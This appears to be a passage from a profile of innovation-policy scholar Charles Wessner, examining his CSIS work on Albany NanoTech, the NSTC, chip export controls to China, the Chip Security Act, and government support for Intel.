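*Regional Renaissance* (Wessner and Howell, 2020) tells the story of New York's Capital Region, which includes Albany, Troy and Schenectady. Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, had written the chapter on foreign governments' chip programs for *Securing the Future*. *Introduction* (Wessner and Howell, 2020) describes the loss of factory jobs across the old industrial regions of the Northeast and Midwest as background, and links it to inequality and to the politics of the 2016 election.

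New York planned to build up research first and use it to attract manufacturing. Over several decades the state paid for university facilities and equipment in nanotechnology, which in Albany has mostly meant chips. Companies came to use the laboratories. State and local leaders also prepared sites and infrastructure for factories, and the chip maker GlobalFoundries opened one in the region. Wessner and Howell credit the effort with thousands of well-paid manufacturing jobs. They think other regions can learn from its main elements, which were public investment in education and research, partnerships with industry, and cooperation among local governments, businesses and universities.

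The state's figures for a more recent project are larger. In December 2023 Governor Kathy Hochul announced $1 billion for a new research center at the Albany NanoTech Complex, which the nonprofit NY CREATES runs. NY CREATES's *Governor Hochul Celebrates Official Opening of Major New R&D Center* describes this money as "leveraging" $9 billion from industry. The word implies that the companies would not have invested without the state, but the ratio alone cannot show that.

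The main difficulty with Albany as a model is that Wessner and Howell chose a region that had succeeded. Other places may have spent heavily on universities and industrial sites and attracted no chip makers. It would help to compare Albany with regions that competed for the same laboratories and factories and lost.

Some of Albany's gains may also have come from other regions. Sematech is an example. From 2001 one of its managers, Randal Goodall, helped secure $200 million for a research program in Albany. Texas, where Sematech was based, passed legislation in 2003 that provided $295 million, partly to fund Sematech and university research. Albany's nanotechnology college eventually absorbed the consortium anyway. This was a success for New York, but part of what it gained had moved from Texas, and both states had paid.

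Economists have the same worry about national subsidies. Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues (2026) summarize the critics' view that such policies can favor less efficient firms and set off a wasteful "subsidy race." They add that subsidies can still do good overall in industries whose benefits cross borders, and examine chips as a possible case. New York could make a similar defense if the research done in Albany helps companies elsewhere. Wessner and Howell mainly answer by pointing to the region's own recovery, which is a reasonable argument for New York taxpayers but does not show whether the country gained.

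### The National Semiconductor Technology Center

The CHIPS Act of 2022 created a National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC), in which companies, universities and government would again share research. CSIS considers it the part of the law most like Sematech, though with a larger budget and a wider scope. It also allows companies from allied countries to take part, which Sematech at first did not.

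There was some disagreement about how closely the center should follow Sematech's model. About 80 percent of Sematech's research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. The Institute for Progress' *How to Make the NSTC a Moonshot Success* (2024) argued that the new center should be more ambitious and not become a low-risk subsidy for research the industry already planned.

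In October 2024, the Commerce Department chose Albany as the center's first research site, with a proposed federal investment of about $825 million (Department of Commerce, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces NY CREATES’ Albany NanoTech Complex*, 2024). The site would work on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength to print the smallest features on advanced chips. Two decades earlier, *Securing the Future* had named EUV as one of the industry's long-term needs.

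Wessner and Howell (2025) made their case for the site in *Albany NanoTech's Potential to Support the National Semiconductor Technology Center*, a CSIS report from February of that year. The decision had already been made, and they defended it by citing Albany's "unique advantages." The site had a strong claim because it already had the laboratories, equipment and industrial partners that a new center would have needed years to assemble.

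Albany also had political support. In remarks carried by the trade publication I-Connect007, Senator Chuck Schumer of New York said he had written the center into the CHIPS Act with Albany as his inspiration. According to the same announcement, the governor's $1 billion helped make the designation possible. Few other regions could count on both kinds of support, which is another reason to be careful about treating Albany as a model.

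At the time of the designation, NY CREATES had signed only a nonbinding memorandum with Natcast, the nonprofit that the Commerce Department had picked to operate the NSTC. The two expected to negotiate a ten-year contract. The EUV facility began operating on July 1, 2025, according to Manufacturing Dive. Two weeks later, Natcast celebrated the formal opening of the facility, one of three main research sites planned for the NSTC (Natcast 2025).

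## Georgetown, CSIS and his recent views on chips, China and AI

### His posts and his co-authors

Wessner is a research professor at Georgetown University, where he teaches global innovation policy, according to his CSIS biography. The biography gives no school, course title or start date, but a talk he gave to students suggests the kind of material he covers. In February 2020, Georgetown Disruptive Tech, a student group, invited him to discuss the strengths of the American innovation system, the rise of China, the telecommunications company Huawei and the importance of venture capital.

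At CSIS, Wessner works with a program that studies how the United States can remain a leading innovator. CSIS's *Renewing American Innovation* lists publications on quantum computing, fusion energy and India's chip industry as well as American semiconductors. Wessner usually writes with Sujai Shivakumar, who directs the program, and often with Thomas Howell, his co-author on the Albany book. Shruti Sharma, a more recent co-author, joined the program as a research intern and now manages it.

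Wessner did so much of this work with others that it is hard to say which arguments began with him. The best guide is his House testimony of April 15, 2026, which he said reflected his own views. However, 11 of its 13 footnotes cite CSIS, and several of those are to pieces he co-wrote.

Intel has given money to the program. In August 2025, Wessner and two colleagues argued for public support of Intel in a CSIS commentary, *Securing the U.S. Industrial Base in Semiconductors*. The commentary discloses the funding and says that Intel did not pay for the commentary itself. A February 2026 commentary on government shareholdings, the largest of which is in Intel, does not repeat the disclosure. This does not show that Intel influenced his views, but readers of the second commentary should know about the funding.

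### Why he thinks export controls are not enough

Wessner told the House subcommittee that weapons, communications, surveillance and navigation all depend on chips, so the military needs a reliable supply. He also argued that recent progress in AI shows how far leadership in technology now depends on leadership in semiconductors. *Growing Challenges for the Semiconductor Design Industry*, an earlier report he wrote with co-authors, made the military point more strongly, warning that an adversary with better chips could gain an advantage in "every aspect of military preparedness."

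Since October 2022 the US government has used export controls to stop companies selling China the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. Wessner supports these limits but testified that they "cannot serve as the sole pillar of U.S. semiconductor strategy." Controls stop being effective once China has substitutes, and he thinks they may encourage China to develop those substitutes sooner.

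He had set out the practical problems a year earlier with Shivakumar and Howell in CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. Governments can keep track of chip-making machines because they are heavy, hard to install and sold in small numbers. Chips are harder to track because they are tiny and made by the million. Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, to make 2 million components for its AI processors. Prosecutors in Singapore charged three men over $390 million worth of servers that contained banned Nvidia chips.

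According to the commentary, keeping the best chips from China makes sense for national security, but controls are "at best a short-term palliative." It rejects the comparison with Cold War limits on trade with the Soviet Union because many of the technologies at issue then were large and slow to change, and the United States and the Soviet Union traded little besides grain.

### Did the controls speed up China's chip industry?

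In March 2026, Wessner, Shivakumar and Howell argued in CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that the main effect of the controls had been to speed up China's replacement of foreign chips and equipment with its own.

They offer a believable explanation of how this could happen. The Chinese government had pressed companies for decades to buy domestic chips, with disappointing results, because foreign chips were generally better. The controls gave those companies their own reason to switch, since they might lose their foreign suppliers. Before the controls tightened, Chinese firms supplied about 10 to 15 percent of the chip-making equipment sold in China. Their share reached 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. The research firm TrendForce expected Chinese companies to hold half of the country's AI chip market in 2026.

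Some of the commentary's other figures support its case less well. It links a 9.8 percent fall in China's chip output in 2022 to the controls, which were in force for less than three months of that year. It also cites growth between 2014 and 2025 in China's capacity to make older types of chip, but that period began eight years before the controls. Chinese chips met only about 30 percent of domestic demand in 2025, against an official target of 70 percent.

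Wessner and his colleagues concede that comprehensive data on localization do not exist. They also say the controls have slowed the use of large AI models in China and limited the country's ability to make chips more advanced than the 7-nanometer generation, which is several years old.

Gregory Allen, who directs the AI center at CSIS, had already disputed the idea that export controls caused China's drive for self-sufficiency. In *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a CSIS report on American and Chinese makers of chip-making equipment that the RAND Corporation funded, he showed that the policy was much older than the controls. A 2006 plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, and a 2015 roadmap set market-share targets for Chinese equipment makers. One of them, Naura, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021.

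Allen also found that research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese equipment companies grew very quickly both before and after the United States imposed controls, though growth slowed somewhat after 2021. China also came to dominate solar cells and became a leader in electric vehicles without US controls to provoke it.

The two sides partly agree. Allen accepts that US actions from 2018 onward made Chinese officials and companies much keener to do without American technology. In 2019 the memory-chip maker YMTC and its suppliers put more than 800 people to work removing American products from YMTC's supply chain. No significant US controls applied to the company at the time, but it feared future ones. This fits Wessner's explanation well, but Allen points out that wanting better equipment is different from being able to make it. The 2022 controls also cut Chinese toolmakers off from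 American parts and expertise.

The recent rise in market share gives Wessner's side some support that Allen could not have considered, because his figures stop at 2023. But the commentary overstates the rise's significance by saying that 35 percent beats an official target of 30 percent. In Allen's account of the 2015 roadmap, the 30 percent target for 2025 applied to equipment for fairly advanced chips, while Wessner and his colleagues say the recent gains probably came from equipment for older chips.

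The controls probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic equipment. There is less evidence that the controls improved that equipment, and some evidence that they held China back. The commentary lists advanced packaging among the innovations the controls encouraged, but a TrendForce analyst told Electronics360 that equipment controls had hindered China's progress in that field.

On policy, Allen and Wessner differ mostly in emphasis. Allen thinks China will pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington does, so the United States should make it as costly as possible. Wessner wants the government to put more of its effort into strengthening American industry, though he does not propose lifting the controls.

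### "The Architecture of AI Leadership"

Wessner and Sharma turned to enforcement in November 2025 with *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a CSIS paper that is mainly a critique of the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the bipartisan bill that May. It would require exporters to build location verification into advanced AI chips within 180 days. The Commerce and Defense departments would then study further measures, such as protection against tampering, and the government could require them within two years.

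One way to check a chip's location is to have it exchange signals with trusted servers in known places and measure the delay. Wessner and Sharma doubt that this would work well. Users could fake or delay the signals, and some data centers have no outside internet connection. Large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip's failure to respond would not prove that anyone had smuggled it. Even an accurate location would reveal little about how a chip is used, because a chip in Singapore could be serving an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

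They worry more that foreign customers would stop trusting American chips. They compare the bill with the Clipper chip, a 1990s US plan to equip consumer devices with encryption keys that the government could access. That plan drove some buyers to foreign alternatives. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, which the company denied.

These are serious objections, though the one about timing is weaker than it looks. Wessner and Sharma say six months is too short because major chip design changes take two to three years. But they also report that Nvidia could add location checks through a firmware update costing less than $1 million, plus a server network costing $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. By comparison, designing a leading AI chip costs $500 million or more. The bill's supporters say companies could comply through software.

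Wessner and Sharma recommend the following instead:

- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, should get more staff, better tools for analyzing supply chains, and officers in countries through which smugglers move chips.
- NIST should review whether controls built into chips are feasible before Congress requires them.
- Foreign buyers who volunteer to have their use of chips verified should get easier access to American technology.
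- Cloud companies should have to check who their customers are and monitor high-risk AI work, because Chinese developers can rent computing power without importing chips.
- The government should spend more on research, universities and technical talent.

There is good evidence for strengthening BIS. According to CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, the bureau has fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million to police hundreds of categories of technology. Reporters have identified at least eight networks smuggling AI chips into China, each with transactions worth more than $100 million. People who want much tighter controls also want a stronger bureau. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* calls for more enforcement funding, along with a ban on all sales of advanced AI chips to companies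 based in China and mandatory location checks.

The cloud proposal is harder to reconcile with the rest of the report. If foreign customers would object to a chip that reveals its location, they might object more to an American cloud company monitoring how they use the chip. Wessner and Sharma compare the checks to those that banks make on their customers, but they don't explain why the checks would damage trust less than location tracking would.

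Most of the report is about enforcing trade rules without making American chip companies less competitive. The risk it addresses is that China will obtain American computing power, particularly for military use. Despite its title, the report has very little to do with AI safety in the usual sense. It does not discuss testing AI models for dangerous abilities, keeping them under human control or preventing accidents. It mentions "baseline safeguards" for AI in the cloud but does not specify what they should be.

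### What he asks Congress to do

The April 2026 testimony contains Wessner's fullest list of things the government should do besides restricting exports:

- **Power and water.** Chip factories need reliable supplies of both. Wessner wants more electricity generation from old and new sources and a modernized grid, and notes that AI is adding to the demand for power.
- **Permitting.** Approvals for new factories should be faster, cheaper and more predictable, while keeping "necessary safeguards."
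- **Research agencies.** Congress should keep investing in NIST and the National Science Foundation, including the latter's new directorate for turning research into products. It should also expand shared research centers such as the one in Albany.
- **Workforce.** The government should pay for more technical training and use tax credits to encourage apprenticeships and partnerships between companies and community colleges.
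- **Green cards.** Foreign students who earn science and engineering degrees in the United States should receive permanent residence when they graduate.
- **Investment tax credit.** Congress should keep the credit for chip factories and perhaps enlarge it, to offset some of China's much larger subsidies.
- **Packaging.** The government should help bring back advanced packaging, the work of connecting finished chips and enclosing them for use.

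The list is sensible, but it has no costs or order of priority, so it gives little help to a committee that cannot afford everything on it. The green card proposal is the most specific. Wessner recommended expanding workforce programs supported by the National Institute for Industry and Career Advancement. CSIS lists him as a member of that organization's advisory board, a connection he does not mention in his written testimony.

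He had given Congress more detailed advice in May 2022, when the House and Senate were reconciling the bills that became the CHIPS Act. Both versions included $52 billion for semiconductors. In CSIS's *The Pillars Necessary for a Strong Domestic Semiconductor Industry*, Wessner, Shivakumar and Howell focused on the planned National Semiconductor Technology Center and used Sematech and Albany as their main American precedents.

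They warned that Congress was asking the center to do two different jobs, looking for scientific breakthroughs, which could take many years, and helping companies bring research to market. In their view, few organizations can do both, with Bell Labs and IMEC among the exceptions. They wanted the center to have a clear "moonshot" goal with a timetable, build on existing laboratories, run an investment fund for new companies, and have outside experts review its work.

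They also suggested that the center consider reporting on failed research. A good example was a consortium in Albany that had developed technology for making chips on larger silicon wafers, then found that no manufacturer planned to use it. They wrote that admitting such failures would give critics ammunition but would save other researchers from repeating them.

Federal support has been less dependable than Wessner and his co-authors hoped. By March 2026, they wrote, most of the CHIPS Act's research funding was on hold.

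### Intel as a national champion

Wessner's most contested proposal is that the government should support a single company, Intel. He and Shivakumar developed the argument in *Too Good to Lose*, a November 2024 CSIS report. American firms such as Nvidia and Qualcomm design many of the world's best chips but rely on TSMC to make them. Intel is the only company based in the United States that might manufacture chips at TSMC's level. If it fails, they argue, the country will depend on foreign companies for its most advanced chips, and a war over Taiwan could cut off much of the supply.

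In *Back & Forth 2*, a CSIS debate, Shivakumar and Wessner said that Intel planned to invest more than $100 billion in the United States by the end of the decade. The Commerce Department had already awarded Intel up to $7.9 billion under the CHIPS Act, but they thought the company might need more.

In the same debate, Christina Alfonso, president of the Council on Global Competition and Innovation, replied that relying on Intel could weaken competition and would put the whole strategy at risk if the company failed. She preferred to spread the money among more companies and spend a larger share on research. The CHIPS Act set aside $39 billion for manufacturing subsidies and $11 billion for research and development.

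Alfonso's alternatives do not quite answer the argument. She praises the performance of AMD's chips, but other companies make most of them. GlobalFoundries manufactures in the United States but, as she says, no longer tries to make the most advanced chips. Her point about risk is stronger. The more important Intel is to national security, the harder it will be for the government to stop paying if the company keeps falling behind.

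The August 2025 commentary tries to deal with this by ruling out a "blank check." Wessner, Shivakumar and Chris Borges suggest government investment, loan guarantees and larger tax credits, and they want the big chip designers to sign long-term contracts with Intel. They say foreign subsidies have made the competition unfair, and note that South Korea kept the memory-chip maker SK Hynix alive through severe downturns. But they admit that customers choose TSMC because it has the best technology and service, and that the government cannot make them buy from Intel.

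That admission matters because Intel's troubles were partly commercial. In *The Intel Challenge and Trump’s Foolhardy Plans for Semiconductor Tariffs*, written for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, Barfield (2025) describes Intel as falling behind first on chips for smartphones and then on chips for training AI. Public money can give Intel time to recover from those mistakes but cannot guarantee that its next chips will be good enough, and the commentary does not specify when the government should give up.

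### Government shareholdings

The Trump administration later converted Intel's CHIPS Act grant into a 9.9 percent stake worth $8.9 billion. By February 2026 the government had committed about $10 billion for shares in private companies, most of it to Intel, according to CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*. The government also held 15 percent of MP Materials, which runs the only rare earth mine in the United States.

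Wessner, Shivakumar and Christina Tutino, a CSIS intern, call government stakes in companies a potentially "pragmatic tool." Buying shares can fund projects that private investors consider too large or slow, and taxpayers may earn a return. They also think a government stake encourages other investors. They cite more than $450 billion in private chip investment since the CHIPS Act passed, but that is evidence about the law's grants and tax credits rather than government shareholdings, which came later.

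Their list of dangers is more persuasive. Officials could push a company into decisions that suit politicians, or give favorable deals to friends. The government could also face a conflict of interest if it owns part of one chip company while setting export rules for the whole industry. It already has a similar conflict with Nvidia and AMD, which pay it a share of their revenue from certain chips in return for permission to sell them to China. The government therefore earns money when it allows exports that its controls might otherwise stop.

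The terms of the Intel deal reduce some of these risks. The government has no seat on the board and has agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Wessner and his co-authors say that in future deals the government should settle such questions at the start and give a clear economic and security reason for buying shares.

They spend less time on whether another policy would work better. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *How the US Is Using Equity Stakes to Support Domestic Critical Minerals* argues that tax credits, faster permitting and measures to stabilize prices can attract more private money in some sectors. In his House testimony two months after the commentary appeared, Wessner asked for tax credits and faster permitting but did not mention government shareholdings.

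The Trump administration has continued to buy stakes in companies. In June 2026, Reuters' *Trump Administration Pivots to Buying Stakes in Critical Sectors* described a growing effort to turn federal grants into shares in materials and mining companies. The Commerce Department had just awarded $500 million to Nvidia-backed SandboxAQ to develop new materials for making chips.
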